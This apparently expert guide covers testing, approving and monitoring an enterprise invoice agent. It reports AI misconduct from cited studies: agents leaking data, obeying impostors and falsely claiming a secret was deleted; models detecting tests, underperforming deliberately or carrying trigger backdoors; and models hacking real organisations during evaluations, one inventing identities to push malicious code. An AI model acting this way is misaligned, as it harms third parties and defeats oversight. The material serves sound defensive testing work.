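|---|---|---|
| Data | 0: tidy, invented invoices | 2: old invoices, including credit notes and bad scans |
| Tools | 1: the same kinds of tool, built by the vendor | 2: copies of the four real systems |
| Permissions | 0: the vendor's settings | 2: the company's settings, including write access to bank details |
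| Users | 0: nobody checks the drafts | 1: two of the six clerks, who know it is a test |
| Length of operation | 0: one afternoon, starting with an empty memory | 1: two weeks, in which notes on suppliers build up |
| Other agents | Not scored, because the invoice agent works alone | Not scored |
| Attackers | 1: a fixed list of attacks | 2: a tester who adapts |
| Consequences | 0: the system discards every change | 1: changes stay in the copy and affect later runs, but no money moves |

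The vendor's test scores 2 out of 14 and the manufacturer's scores 11, but the totals matter less than the individual scores. A test with full marks for everything except permissions would score 12 and still miss the agent's access to bank details.

What needs to be realistic depends on what the CISO wants to know. A tester checking whether a hidden instruction can change bank details needs the agent's real permissions and a capable attacker, but not clerks. Testing whether clerks would notice a wrong account number requires clerks with a normal workload, preferably for several weeks, because people tend to check less carefully after a long run of correct drafts.

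### Where to run the test

| Setting | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed benchmark | How several agents compare on the same tasks | How an agent behaves with this company's data and permissions |
| Simulated company | How an agent handles long tasks, colleagues and rare events | Faults in the real systems that the simulation's builders didn't know about |
| Copy of the firm's systems | What the real permissions and connections allow | How staff, suppliers and fraudsters respond over months |
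| Live laboratory, where people interact freely with running agents | Failures that nobody thought to look for | How often those failures happen |
| Shadow mode, in which the agent runs alongside staff without power to act | How accurate it is on today's work | What happens after its actions take effect |
| Limited live use | Whether the whole process works, including the people who check | Failures too rare to turn up in a small trial |

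AgentCanary and τ-bench, the set of simulated customer-service tasks, are both fixed benchmarks, and τ-bench shows how realistic such a benchmark can be. A language model plays the customer, the agent has a written company policy and a database, and software compares the database's final state with the correct one. A 2025 successor, τ²-bench, also gives the simulated customer things to do, such as restarting a phone while the agent gives instructions. These features make the users and the consequences more realistic than in a list of questions, though the company and its database are still invented.

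Shadow mode can reveal faults that invented data would hide. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) describes an agent at a Vietnamese bank that screened new customers against sanctions lists. In shadow mode, it processed 27 cases correctly but missed two matches with a United Nations list. A simulation then traced the problem to a rule for converting names that dropped the accent marks from Vietnamese letters, so the agent would have passed a test that used only English names.

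The manufacturer could first shortlist agents with a benchmark, then attack the chosen agent on a copy of its own systems, and then measure the agent's accuracy in shadow mode. After that, it could let the agent prepare payments for 20 suppliers. Attacks mostly belong on the copy, because a doctored invoice in live use might lead to a real payment.

### "Agents of Chaos"

The most detailed published account of a live laboratory is *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026). The researchers, many of them at Northeastern University, set up six agents on the OpenClaw framework, four using the model Kimi K2.5 and two using Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent ran day and night on its own virtual machine (a computer simulated in software) and had long-term memory, an email account and access to the chat service Discord. The agents had no limits on their tools and could rewrite their own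 instructions.

Each agent had an owner, but other people could write to it too. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers tried to make the agents misbehave in any way they could think of. They found at least ten significant security breaches. The paper describes eleven cases in detail and another five in which the agents largely withstood the attack.

Many failures began with a request from someone other than the agent's owner. One researcher claimed to be in a hurry and got an agent to hand over a list of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with him, and then the full text of nine. Another agent refused to reveal a social security number in an email, but when a researcher asked for the whole email, the agent sent it with that number and a bank account number included. The manufacturer could test for this by having an unauthorised clerk ask the invoice agent for a supplier's account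 number, and later for everything it has on that supplier.

Some failures appeared only because the agents ran for days and in several places. A researcher changed his display name to that of an agent's owner. In the channel where the two had already talked, the agent checked the account's permanent ID and refused his requests. In a new private channel, the agent lacked that history and accepted the name. He then got the agent to delete the files that held its memory and settings and give him administrative access.

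In another case, a researcher persuaded an agent to save a link to rules that he could edit. After he changed the rules, the agent removed people from the chat server and tried to get other agents to shut down. It also sent the link to another agent without being asked. A test that began every run with an empty memory would have missed this attack. The invoice agent could have a similar weakness if its notes contained links to suppliers' invoicing instructions and it gained a tool for opening those links.

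Agents also reported success when they had failed. One agent agreed to delete an email containing a secret but had no tool for deleting emails. With the researcher's approval, it reset its email program, which cut off its access to the mailbox, and claimed that the secret was gone. Its owner found the email still in the mailbox.

The agents resisted some attacks. One rejected more than 14 variations on fake administrator commands, and another refused to alter stored emails even though it had the technical means. Two agents correctly dismissed an impostor who said that their owner's accounts had been hacked, but they confirmed their decision by messaging the owner's Discord account, which a real hacker would have controlled. A tester who recorded only the outcome would have counted this as a pass.

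Shapira and colleagues say they wanted to show that critical vulnerabilities exist under realistic conditions, not to estimate failure rates. They didn't document every failed attack, so nobody can calculate a rate from their results. The set-up was also less realistic in some respects than it sounds. Few companies would knowingly give an office agent unlimited control of its machine. Scheduled tasks often failed to start, and people prompted most of the agents' actions. A CISO can still use the eleven cases as test scenarios, since an attack that worked once in the laboratory is worth trying on the company's own agent.

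### A simulated enterprise and a certificate

Live laboratories depend on the testers' imagination. Tuan and Sanyal tried to make testing more systematic by having a language model write the scenarios. Their pilot covered fintech, banking, insurance and healthcare, with rules from the United States and Vietnam.

One study compared four ways of prompting a model to write scenarios. The prompt contained either only the agent's role and industry, a set of invented personas and scenario types, extracts from a description of the industry's rules, or the full description in structured form, which the study calls an ontology. The model wrote 1,800 scenarios, which the study checked against 125 requirements taken from laws and official rules.

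Scenarios based on the ontology covered 48% of the requirements, and those based on personas covered 33%. This difference was statistically significant and appeared again with two other models. But scenarios based on the extracts covered 45%, and those from the simplest prompt covered 41%, so chance could explain the ontology's lead over them. Even the best method missed more than half of the requirements. A company that lets a model write its tests should therefore compare them with its own list of rules.

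Tuan and Sanyal also planted 25 faults in agents' instructions, such as a wrong threshold or a missing regulation. Depending on the method, the scenarios should have revealed 55% to 64% of the faults but revealed only 40% to 57%. The manufacturer can check its own test the same way. For example, it could tell a copy of the invoice agent that an invoice may exceed its order by 10%, then see whether the testers notice.

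In the proposed certification scheme, an agent that passes at least 95% of its scenarios gets approval, though no agent in the pilot did. A person decides about agents that score between 80% and 95%, and software blocks agents that score lower. The certificate covers one version of the agent, so any change to its code, model or ontology cancels it.

This approach is sensible in principle but largely untried. Tuan and Sanyal call the thresholds illustrative and haven't compared them with incidents in real deployments. The software that would run the simulations and block failed agents was still a design. A single pass rate also gives every failure the same weight, so an invoice agent could score 96% while failing the one scenario about bank details.

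The evidence has other weaknesses. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote and judged the scenarios in the main study, the same person designed the ontology and the list of requirements, and Tuan founded the company that develops the platform. The study is therefore modest evidence about how to write tests, and it can't show that certified agents cause less harm.

### When an agent detects the test

An agent may behave differently if something in its input suggests a test. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's ability to distinguish tests from real use. The invoice agent could easily notice a company called Test Supplier Ltd, 200 emails sent in the same minute, or a mailbox with no messages from before Monday.

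*Evasive Intelligence* (Aonzo, Francillon and colleagues, 2026) compares the problem with one that security researchers have faced for decades. Analysts run suspicious programs in a sandbox, an isolated environment where they can do no damage. Some malicious programs check for signs of the sandbox and stay harmless until they reach a victim's computer. When an analyst sees nothing bad, it may therefore be only because the program recognised the sandbox.

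Aonzo and colleagues argue that any adaptive system that can observe the conditions of its test may respond to them, whatever the reason. They don't claim that agents are malicious. They consider such a response plausible when an agent works over many steps, can use tools to examine its surroundings, and is more likely to be deployed or kept in use if it appears safe. Most business agents meet the first two criteria to some degree. The third is harder to establish because a customer can't see what the developer's training rewarded.

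There is fairly good evidence that models can detect tests. Studies cited by Aonzo and colleagues found that simple classifiers could tell test prompts from real ones by reading a model's internal activity, and that this ability grew with model size. Abdelnabi and colleagues mention a benchmark that asked agents to find obscure information online. After processing about 30 million tokens (small pieces of text), some agents began to recognise the test and searched the web for its specification.

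Evidence that detecting a test changes a model's behaviour is weaker. In one experiment, researchers trained models to misbehave only when a trigger, such as a certain year, appeared in the prompt. In other experiments, models sometimes underperformed on purpose in tests of their abilities. Aonzo and colleagues describe this evidence as preliminary and limited to controlled conditions. Nobody seems to know how often an ordinary business agent acts differently because it has detected a test.

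Most of their proposals are easy enough to adopt anyway. They recommend listing everything in the test that could reveal that it is a test, and running the same tasks in several versions of the environment, for example with different logging or delays. Testers should report the worst result, though with many versions it may partly be bad luck. They also suggest giving the agent access to realistic systems while blocking irreversible actions, then comparing its behaviour there with its behaviour in the standard test.

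The manufacturer could do this by mixing 20 doctored invoices into a normal day's post while the agent runs in shadow mode. If the agent followed far more of the hidden instructions than it had on the copy, the earlier result was too optimistic. The cause might be evaluation awareness or messier data, but either way the company would have to act on the higher figure.

Aonzo and colleagues also treat an agent's attempts to examine its surroundings as a warning sign. This would work well for the invoice agent, which has no reason to check what machine it runs on, but it would cause many false alarms with a coding agent, which often needs to know. Finally, they propose repeating hostile tests at unpredictable times after deployment.

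### Tests that reached real organisations

Realistic surroundings can also make a test dangerous. In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its past cybersecurity test runs for similar behaviour. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations.

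The models had been looking for a piece of hidden information in a fictional company's network. They had been told that everything was simulated and that they had no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing contractor, Irregular. The earliest incident dated from April. When Anthropic contacted two of the organisations, neither had noticed anything.

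In one incident, the fictional company shared its name with a real website's domain, and Claude Opus 4.7 took data from the real company. It eventually recognised the system was real but carried on. In another, Claude Mythos 5 reasoned that its planned action would be a real attack if it were on the real internet, but then decided it was in a simulation, partly because the systems showed the year as 2026. A newer research model stopped when it realised its target was real. Anthropic warns against concluding too much from three uncontrolled cases.

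In this case, the models seem to have been less careful because they believed nothing was real. People usually worry about the opposite, that an agent will behave better when it suspects a test. An unrealistic test could therefore make an agent look either safer or more dangerous than it is.

A week later, Meta disclosed a similar case. According to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (2026), a misconfiguration during testing by Irregular gave a Meta model internet access, and the model exploited a flaw in another company's service. The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) cites a report that the model was Muse Spark 1.1. Meta gave few other details. Irregular told NPR that the incident was of the same nature as Anthropic's (WUWM, 2026). The two disclosures are therefore at least as much evidence about Irregular's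 test set-up as about the developers' models.

*Incident Report* (2026), from the UK government's testing institute, AISI, describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise with seven models. The testers deliberately gave the models internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse, because they wanted to measure the models' full abilities. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

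In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented identities to persuade a volunteer to accept it, but the volunteer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm but admits that only human vigilance prevented harm in several cases. A second testing organisation reported similar behaviour on the same day, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

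The 10 runs out of 122 don't give a usable failure rate. The runs weren't independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that agents in later runs found and used. Some runs also had faulty instructions that made the exercise appear impossible by permitted means. The faulty instructions don't fully explain the failures, because agents also overstepped in some runs where they had everything they needed.

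Willison found the attacks entirely unsurprising, given the open internet access and missing filters. AISI accepts that its choices helped enable them, but says it hadn't expected behaviour of this kind and severity. It had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models and hadn't reconsidered soon enough as models improved. A company could easily make the same mistake by reusing an old test environment for a newer model.

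Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* argued that the first two developers' disclosures didn't establish an industry pattern but did show that the risk was no longer hypothetical. An invoice test is much less likely to end this way than a hacking exercise with the filters off, but leaving a connection unchecked is an ordinary mistake, and copies of business systems often contain unchecked connections.

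### Safeguards for a company's own test

Each of these mistakes suggests a precaution.

| What went wrong | Precaution when testing the invoice agent |
|---|---|
| Anthropic and its contractor misunderstood each other about internet access | Before the first run, try to reach an outside website and the bank from the agent's test machine |
| A fictional company shared its name with a real website | Give invented suppliers addresses ending in .test, which nobody can register |
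| The instructions set no limits on where to search | List the permitted systems in the instructions, and block all others outside the model |
| Agents left material that later runs used | Restore the copy after each run, unless the test is about memory |
| AISI's general security monitoring raised the alarm three days after the behaviour began | Have someone watch the runs who can stop them at once |
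| Some tasks seemed impossible by permitted means | Check that every task has a permitted ending, such as passing the invoice to a clerk |

The last precaution still allows dead ends, such as invoices that cite nonexistent orders. The tester should include these on purpose, in a closed environment.

The copy may contain the bank details of 2,000 suppliers, so it needs the same protection as the original. It may also contain working passwords or a live connection from the payment system to the bank. The manufacturer should replace these credentials before the agent starts, so that a mistake in the network settings can't turn a test payment into a real one.

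Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest planting canaries, hidden values that an agent wouldn't come across if it did its task honestly. The manufacturer could put an invented account number in a folder outside the agent's task. If that number turned up in a draft payment or a summary, the agent would have gone outside its task, and the tester should discard the score. Canaries also guard against cheating. Abdelnabi and colleagues cite an audit in which agents could exploit every task in some well-known benchmarks, for example by rewriting the test results.

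They warn against relying on the model's own restraint, which they call inner protections, to keep a test contained. In AISI's exercise, the testers didn't explicitly instruct the agents to leave real people alone because they hadn't thought it necessary with well-trained models. Such an instruction is easy to add and may help, but only in addition to a closed network.

### Are realistic tests too costly and too specific?

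Realistic tests take a lot of work. If an engineer needs 10 days to build the copy of the manufacturer's systems, a tester spends 5 days on attacks, and clerks spend about 12 days reviewing 3,000 drafts at two minutes each, the test costs roughly €11,000 at €400 a day. That is a little more than two fraudulent payments of €4,800, which seems reasonable for a company with 6,000 invoices a month. It would be poor value for a firm with 10 invoices a day, which could instead check the agent's permissions directly and run it in shadow mode for a few weeks.

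There are also ways to spend less on testing. In *From Controlled to the Wild*, Conde, Mendes and colleagues (2026) propose a method for evaluating AI agents that search for security flaws. Most of the team works for Ethiack, a security company. The method isn't specific to office agents, but much of it applies to them. The team recommends recording when each flaw turns up, so that testers can stop once further work finds little, and using a smaller, representative set of targets for routine experiments. They also combine the findings from repeated runs, because an agent may take a different path each time and find different flaws.

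Conde and colleagues point out that nobody knows all the right answers to a realistic test in advance, so experts have to keep correcting the answer key. If the invoice agent rejects an invoice that the key marks as valid, someone in accounts should check whether the agent has found a duplicate that the clerks missed last year. Without such checks, the better of two agents could get the lower score.

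The objection about comparison is harder to answer. A result from the manufacturer's supplier database can't be compared with a vendor's result from another company, and may not even be comparable with the manufacturer's own result from last year if the database has changed. For security benchmarks, Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest combining a stable set of tasks for comparisons over time with a second set that testers keep up to date. The manufacturer could test every agent it considers, and every later version, on the same 100 invoices and add 50 recent ones each time.

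Comparable test results matter most while the company is choosing between agents. After that, the CISO mainly needs to know what the chosen agent can do with the permissions it has been given, and a test too specific for anyone else to use may be the only way to find out. If the company can afford to make only one part of the test realistic, it should usually be the permissions.

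## Approving an agent, monitoring it and testing it again

After the manufacturer has tested the invoice agent with its real permissions, someone has to decide whether the results are good enough. Many companies seem to skip this decision. In a survey by the vendor Optro, 45% of respondents knew or suspected that their organisation often deployed agents without formal approval or review, according to IT Brew's *AI agents continue to drive tech industry*. Only 10% of chief information officers could describe the core governance information for every agent in use, according to *Why change your IT operating model now for agentic AI?* by the consultancy Oliver Wyman.

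### Evidence, assurance and acceptance

Evidence is anything another person can check, such as a list of permissions or the records of 300 test runs. Assurance is the confidence that the evidence justifies in a claim, for example that the agent can't change bank details. Residual risk is the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. Risk acceptance is the risk owner's decision to run the agent despite that risk.

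As Blakley pointed out, a signature accepting a risk doesn't reduce it. If the finance director signed a form accepting that the agent might change bank details, the form would record who decided and when, which is useful after an incident. But the supplier database would still accept the same tool calls. Only a change to the deployment, such as removing the agent's permission to change those details, makes a loss less likely or smaller.

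In his interview with Help Net Security, Blakley also recommended defining success before a pilot starts and rescoring the project if it causes security or operational costs after launch. Without limits set in advance, a team that has spent months on a pilot can easily persuade itself that the error rate it measured is good enough.

### Approving the invoice agent

The finance director asks to use the agent for invoices of up to €10,000 that come from existing suppliers and cite a purchase order. That is about 4,000 of the 6,000 invoices the company receives each month. The agent may read the mailbox, look up orders, propose new telephone numbers and draft payments. Clerks handle everything else.

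The next step is to list the harms. IT Brew's *How to catch and kill a rogue agent* reports that Scale AI, which tests agents for other companies, starts each project with a written list. It usually has about 15 categories, each with examples of safe, bad and borderline output. The manufacturer's list can be shorter. Four things must not happen: a change to bank details, a payment that nobody released, a leak of one supplier's prices to another, and the deletion of the agent's logs. Some wrong drafts are tolerable because clerks check them. The finance director sets the limit at 2.5% of drafts before anyone sees a result.

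The team then runs its tests on a copy of the company's systems, with these invented results.

| Test | Result | What the company does |
|---|---|---|
| Change a bank account number with the agent's credentials | The database accepts the change | IT puts a small service in front of the database that passes on only contact details, and the service blocks all 20 attempts in a retest |
| Look up a competitor's order | The system returns it | IT limits searches to orders from the supplier that sent the invoice |
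| Release a payment and delete a log | Both systems refuse | Nothing |
| Process 300 of last year's invoices | 6 wrong drafts, none of them to the wrong supplier | Clerks go on checking every draft |
| Process 200 doctored emails from a tester who adapts | 4 lead the agent to propose a false telephone number | A clerk must ring the old number before any change |
| Plant 20 errors in the drafts that clerks check | The clerks catch 17 | The screen now shows the invoice, the order and the draft side by side |
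| Suspend the agent during a run | One old token still works an hour later | IT makes tokens expire after five minutes and repeats the test |

The team can now estimate the residual risk. If 2% of 4,000 drafts are wrong, clerks see 80 wrong drafts a month. If they miss 15% of those, 12 wrong payments a month reach the finance manager. This estimate is rough because the test used only 20 planted errors. The share that clerks miss could plausibly be from 3% to 38%, which would mean about 3 to 30 wrong payments a month. Last year, clerks working without the agent let through about 10 a month.

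The measured rate of wrong drafts is within the finance director's limit, but with 6 errors in 300, the true rate could be a little over 4%. She therefore approves the agent for only 200 suppliers, for six months, and signs as the risk owner. The approval specifies the exact model version, instructions, tools and permissions that the team tested. It also states the residual risk, the conditions in the table and the CISO's power to suspend the agent.

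Another finance director could reasonably have refused. The agent may make at least as many mistakes as the clerks did, so the case for it depends on the time it saves.

### How little a clean test proves

The agent drafted no payment to the wrong supplier in 300 runs, but the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is still about 1%. This bound is the failure rate at which a test with no failures would happen 5% of the time. If each run fails independently with probability *p*, then *n* runs all succeed with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives almost exactly 3/*n* for large *n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

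| Runs without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in 4,000 invoices a month |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 120 |
| 300 | 1% | 40 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 12 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 4 |
| 12,000 | 0.025% | 1 |

An agent that completes 300 test runs without an error could still send 40 payments a month to the wrong supplier. The true number may well be far lower, but the test alone doesn't show that.

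The bound also assumes that the test runs resemble the agent's real work and don't depend on one another. Running 30 invoices ten times each gives 300 runs but little evidence about how the agent handles invoices unlike those 30. Clean runs also can't establish a limit on what a new attack could do, however many there are.

A company can't practically run enough tests to rely on the model's behaviour to prevent harms that must never happen. A control boundary is much easier to test. If the service in front of the supplier database has no function for changing an account number, the CISO would learn more from a few direct attempts to change one and a look at the service's code than from 12,000 runs of the agent without a failure.

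### From drafting payments to making small ones

In the Oliver Wyman survey, 70% of chief information officers still required human approval at each step. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend giving an agent more access and independence in phases, and using continuous evaluation to decide when to extend or withdraw them. After the Hugging Face incident, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated in a July notice that autonomy should increase only as confidence and assurance mature. Neither document gives numbers, so the manufacturer has to choose its own.

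| Stage | What the agent may do | Moves forward after | Moves back after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited drafting | Draft payments for 200 suppliers, about 400 invoices a month | 1,000 drafts, with no more than 25 wrong and no action outside the scope | Any action outside the scope, or 6 wrong drafts in a week |
| Full drafting | Draft payments for all 2,000 suppliers, about 4,000 invoices a month | 1,000 consecutive drafts under €200 without a serious error | Any action outside the scope, or 35 wrong drafts in a week |
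| Small payments | Release payments under €200, up to €2,000 a day in total, to accounts that haven't changed for 90 days | A new approval | One payment to the wrong supplier, or losses of €500 in a month |

The company should count errors in the agent's drafts before clerks correct them. A later count would also reflect the clerks' corrections, and clerks no longer check small payments at the last stage.

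If 300 invoices a month are under €200, collecting 1,000 of them takes a little over three months. If none of the 1,000 has a serious error, the upper bound on the error rate would be 0.3%, or about one serious error a month, costing at most €200. If that estimate is too low, the daily cap would still limit the loss to €2,000 before someone checked the next morning, even if every payment was wrong.

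The estimate might well be wrong, because the new permission changes what a fraudster can gain. A false invoice for €190 is hardly worth sending while clerks check everything, but someone may send dozens once small payments go out automatically. The manufacturer should therefore repeat its attacks on the copy, this time with small invoices, before the last stage.

The company should also talk to its bank. In IT-Online's *Will 2027 be the year of AI consequences?* (2026), Adam Neiberg, who manages global banking at the software company SAS, predicts that agents will begin transferring money in 2027. He says banks will have to establish whether a customer authorised the agent and whether a given payment falls within its mandate. If the bank freezes payments because their pattern is unfamiliar, the company's suppliers will be paid late.

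The finance director should sign off before the agent moves to the next stage, but a switch should be enough to move it back. The agencies recommend keeping earlier versions so that a company can return to known good behaviour. They also want to stop an agent approved for low-risk work from drifting into riskier work by itself, so the stage should be a setting in the payment system that the agent can't edit.

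### What ends a result's validity

A test result applies to the deployment as it was when tested. Dehghantanha and Homayoun advise companies to treat changes to an agent's instructions, policies and abilities as changes to a production system, with a risk assessment and a gradual release. Each kind of change to the invoice agent calls for different tests.

| Change | Example | What to test again |
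|---|---|---|
| Model | The provider retires the old version | Ordinary invoices and hidden instructions |
| Instructions | Finance tells the agent to check every available record | Actions outside the scope, especially when an order is missing |
| Tool | The agent gains the ability to reply to suppliers | Everything, because the agent could now leak data |
| Permission | A database upgrade resets the agent's access | Forbidden actions, tried directly with the agent's credentials |
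| Data source | Suppliers start to upload invoices to a website | Hidden instructions that arrive through the website |
| Users | Purchasing staff begin to put questions to the agent | Requests from people with limited rights |

A company can detect most of these changes automatically. Dehghantanha and Homayoun suggest recording a hash for the instructions, policies and list of tools. A hash is a short code computed from a file that changes if anyone edits the file. Software can recompute the hashes at start-up and refuse to run the agent if they differ from those in the approval.

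Results can also go out of date even if no one changes the agent. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), a study of how measurement failures in AI systems escape notice, lists shifts in incoming data and growing prompts among the causes of drift. Both could affect the invoice agent, whose notes on suppliers grow every day. Forrester's *please test your ai agents like at all* observes that companies often rerun their fixed set of test cases only after a notable change. The manufacturer should also run them on a schedule, perhaps every month.

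### Silent model updates

A change of model is the hardest change to notice, because the provider can make it without telling anyone. Blakley says the interface, settings and version number can all stay the same while the model behind them begins to reason differently. He leads security for a product that ranks security flaws by urgency. If the product's model changes, a flaw marked for immediate repair yesterday could rank as a low priority today, although the flaw has not changed.

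His team keeps a set of scenarios built around critical assets, known vulnerabilities and the systems the business depends on. It runs them regularly as a regression test and compares the outputs with baselines it has validated. The team looks for changes in how the model interprets risk, what it recommends, how it handles data and what permissions it uses. It also pins the model to one fixed version where the provider allows this.

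Blakley can't name a silent update that caused an incident at his company, but he adds that this "may only mean we weren't measuring the right thing." His account therefore can't show how well the method works.

Other research suggests that silent changes are fairly common. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly queries to models that providers host for customers. Comparing the probabilities the models gave to possible outputs revealed 37 suspected changes at 7 providers, 34 of them to open-weight models, which anyone can download. Nobody could confirm most of the changes. Two providers declined to share details, though one of them said it made changes regularly. A shift in these probabilities also may not affect anything a customer cares about.

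Ordinary monitoring would probably miss such a change, because it usually counts technical errors, and a model that has begun to pick the wrong order still produces a valid tool call. In March 2023, developers reported that GPT-4 followed instructions differently and had changed its coding style, although OpenAI had announced no update. *Evaluation Blindness* says that no production alert fired, and estimates that companies take between a day and several weeks to detect such drift.

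Checking for changes is getting cheaper. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) presents a method that looks for prompts on which even a tiny change to the model strongly alters the output, then sends those prompts repeatedly. According to the study, which tested the method on 131 hosted models and services, this costs about a thirtieth as much as alternatives. The method doesn't show whether the new behaviour is worse, but the manufacturer could run its invoice scenarios whenever it detects a change.

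*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes treating a model like any other software a company depends on. A compatibility gate would test each update against the company's own safety and performance standards, and block any update that failed until someone had reviewed the failure. This is a sound idea if the provider offers fixed versions. If the provider swaps the model without changing its name, the company can't test the new one first, and can only try to detect the change quickly and hand the work back to clerks.

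The contract may not protect the buyer if an agent's behaviour changes. Gartner's *AI Model Updates* advises companies that sell AI products to state in contracts that drift in behaviour is natural and doesn't breach a warranty, and to make customers responsible for monitoring high-risk results. A buyer should look for such a clause and ask for fixed versions and advance notice of changes.

Model changes are now a general concern for IT managers. In November, *Rein in AI agents and retest when models change, IT leaders warn* (Murphy, 2026) listed the challenges that seven technology leaders expected in 2027, which included changing models and agents' permissions. In the same month, Jay Upchurch, the chief information officer of SAS, told IT-Online that his counterparts would have to know what each agent can access, what it is authorised to do and who is accountable when it acts. These are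 opinions about the coming year, and SAS sells AI software, but the opinions are consistent with Blakley's practice.

### Regression thresholds

A company that reruns its scenarios needs to know how much worse a result can get before it blocks the new version. Dehghantanha and Homayoun give the example of a rule that the rate of unsafe actions may not rise by more than two percentage points for any type of attack. They haven't tested this rule.

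The limit should depend on the harm. A rise of two percentage points in wrong drafts would give the clerks 80 extra corrections a month, which is a nuisance, but the same rise in payments to the wrong supplier would be a disaster. The company should also compare each version with the one it originally approved. If it compared each version only with the previous one, five updates in a row could each add two points, for a total rise of ten, without exceeding the limit.

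Small tests make any such limit unreliable. Suppose the true rate is 2% for both the old and the new version, and the company tests each version 200 times. Chance alone will push the measured rate up by more than two points in about one comparison in 20. If the company tests six types of attack this way, roughly one harmless update in four would fail. If the true rate had doubled to 4%, the limit would miss the change more than half the time.

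The number of runs needed per version to detect a rise from *p*₁ to *p*₂ is approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none (the significance level), and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real (the power). For a rise from 2% to 4%, the formula gives about 1,140 runs of each version.

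| Rise in the failure rate | Runs per version | Extra failures in 4,000 invoices a month |
|---|---|---|
| 2% to 3% | 3,820 | 40 |
| 2% to 4% | 1,140 | 80 |
| 2% to 7% | 270 | 200 |

The cost of testing depends mostly on the price of each run. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) calculates that detecting a 10-point drop in an agent's success rate takes about 100 runs per scenario. For 50 scenarios at $5 to $15 a run, one check would cost between $25,000 and $75,000. But the paper's own experiments used simpler agents, and their 7,605 runs cost $227 in total, or about 3 cents each. At that price, 1,140 runs of the invoice agent would cost about $34.

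Bhardwaj, an independent researcher who built the testing tool he describes, suggests stopping a test as soon as the evidence is strong enough in either direction. In his experiments, this cut the number of runs by 78%. He also adds "inconclusive" to the usual pass and fail verdicts, for tests with too few runs to distinguish a real change from chance. This is useful because a team under pressure to release an update will tend to read an unclear result as a pass.

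The manufacturer can also reduce the number of runs by testing mostly difficult cases. If the agent goes wrong on 10% of invoices with a mistyped order number, the manufacturer needs only about 200 runs per version to detect a rise to 20%. A test of only these invoices can't be used to estimate total monthly errors, but it gives an earlier warning that the model has got worse.

### What to log and how to recognise normal behaviour

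Between tests, the company depends on its logs. An investigator should be able to reconstruct any payment from them without asking the agent. For the €4,800 invoice, the log would need to include the email and attachment, the model version, the instructions and the notes the model received. It would also need to include each tool call with its result, any blocked calls, and the names of the people who approved the payment. One reference number should link all of these.

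Dehghantanha and Homayoun recommend storing logs on a separate machine in a form that allows additions but no changes. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also recommend logging every change to an agent's identity and privileges. To protect sensitive data, Dehghantanha and Homayoun suggest keeping hashes of a tool's inputs and outputs. A hash can prove that a record hasn't been altered, but it doesn't reveal the old telephone number, so the manufacturer also needs a protected copy of any original values it wants to restore.

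Some alerts can be set without knowing how an agent normally behaves. The invoice agent has no reason to try to release a payment during the drafting stages, so a single blocked attempt should trigger an alert. Other alerts depend on a baseline, a record of what the agent usually does. TechRadar's *Enterprise AI needs a new model for behavioral intelligence*, written by a field CISO at the monitoring vendor Exabeam, recommends building one for each agent from the applications it uses, the data it reads or changes, and the privileges it normally exercises. Baselines designed for people don't suit agents, which may legitimately work at 3 a.m. or contact dozens of services within seconds.

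The manufacturer could build its baseline during shadow mode and the first weeks of drafting. Suppose the agent usually looks up one to three orders per invoice and proposes about four new telephone numbers a day. Twelve lookups for one invoice, or 30 new numbers in a day, would trigger a review. The baseline should include at least one month-end, when invoices pile up, or the first busy week will cause many false alarms.

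### What anomaly detection misses

Harmful activity doesn't always look unusual. If a fraudster gets the agent to propose one false telephone number, the agent proposes five numbers that day instead of four. Detection tools tuned to normal behaviour may also fail to catch an attacker who acts under a trusted agent's identity, as in the agencies' procurement example, until much later. The TechRadar article adds that actions that are each legitimate can do harm in combination. The manufacturer could watch for a combination it already fears, such as a new telephone number followed within a month by a request to change bank details, but it can't list every combination.

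A baseline also treats existing faults as normal. If the agent had mishandled credit notes from its first day, the detector would learn that pattern and might raise an alarm only after someone fixed the fault. If the software keeps updating the baseline from recent behaviour, slow deterioration becomes part of the baseline too. The company most needs the baseline when the agent changes, but every approved change makes part of it obsolete.

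Some mistakes, such as the household insurer's wrong entry for an occupied house, can't be recognised from the agent's activity. A company therefore needs people to compare a random sample of actions with the original requests. If clerks checked 50 runs a week, in the first week they would have a 92% chance of finding a fault that affects 5% of runs. They would find a fault that affects one run in 1,000 only about once every 20 weeks.

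Speed also limits what monitoring can do. Arvind Parthasarathi, the founder of the incident-response company CYGNVS, says in IT Brew's *AI agents learned to talk big in 2026* (2026) that some AI incidents go "from zero to max in 90 minutes". He sells help with such incidents and gives no supporting figures. Still, an alert left unread overnight is of little use, so software should respond automatically to the most serious alerts.

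### Stopping the agent and dealing with its work

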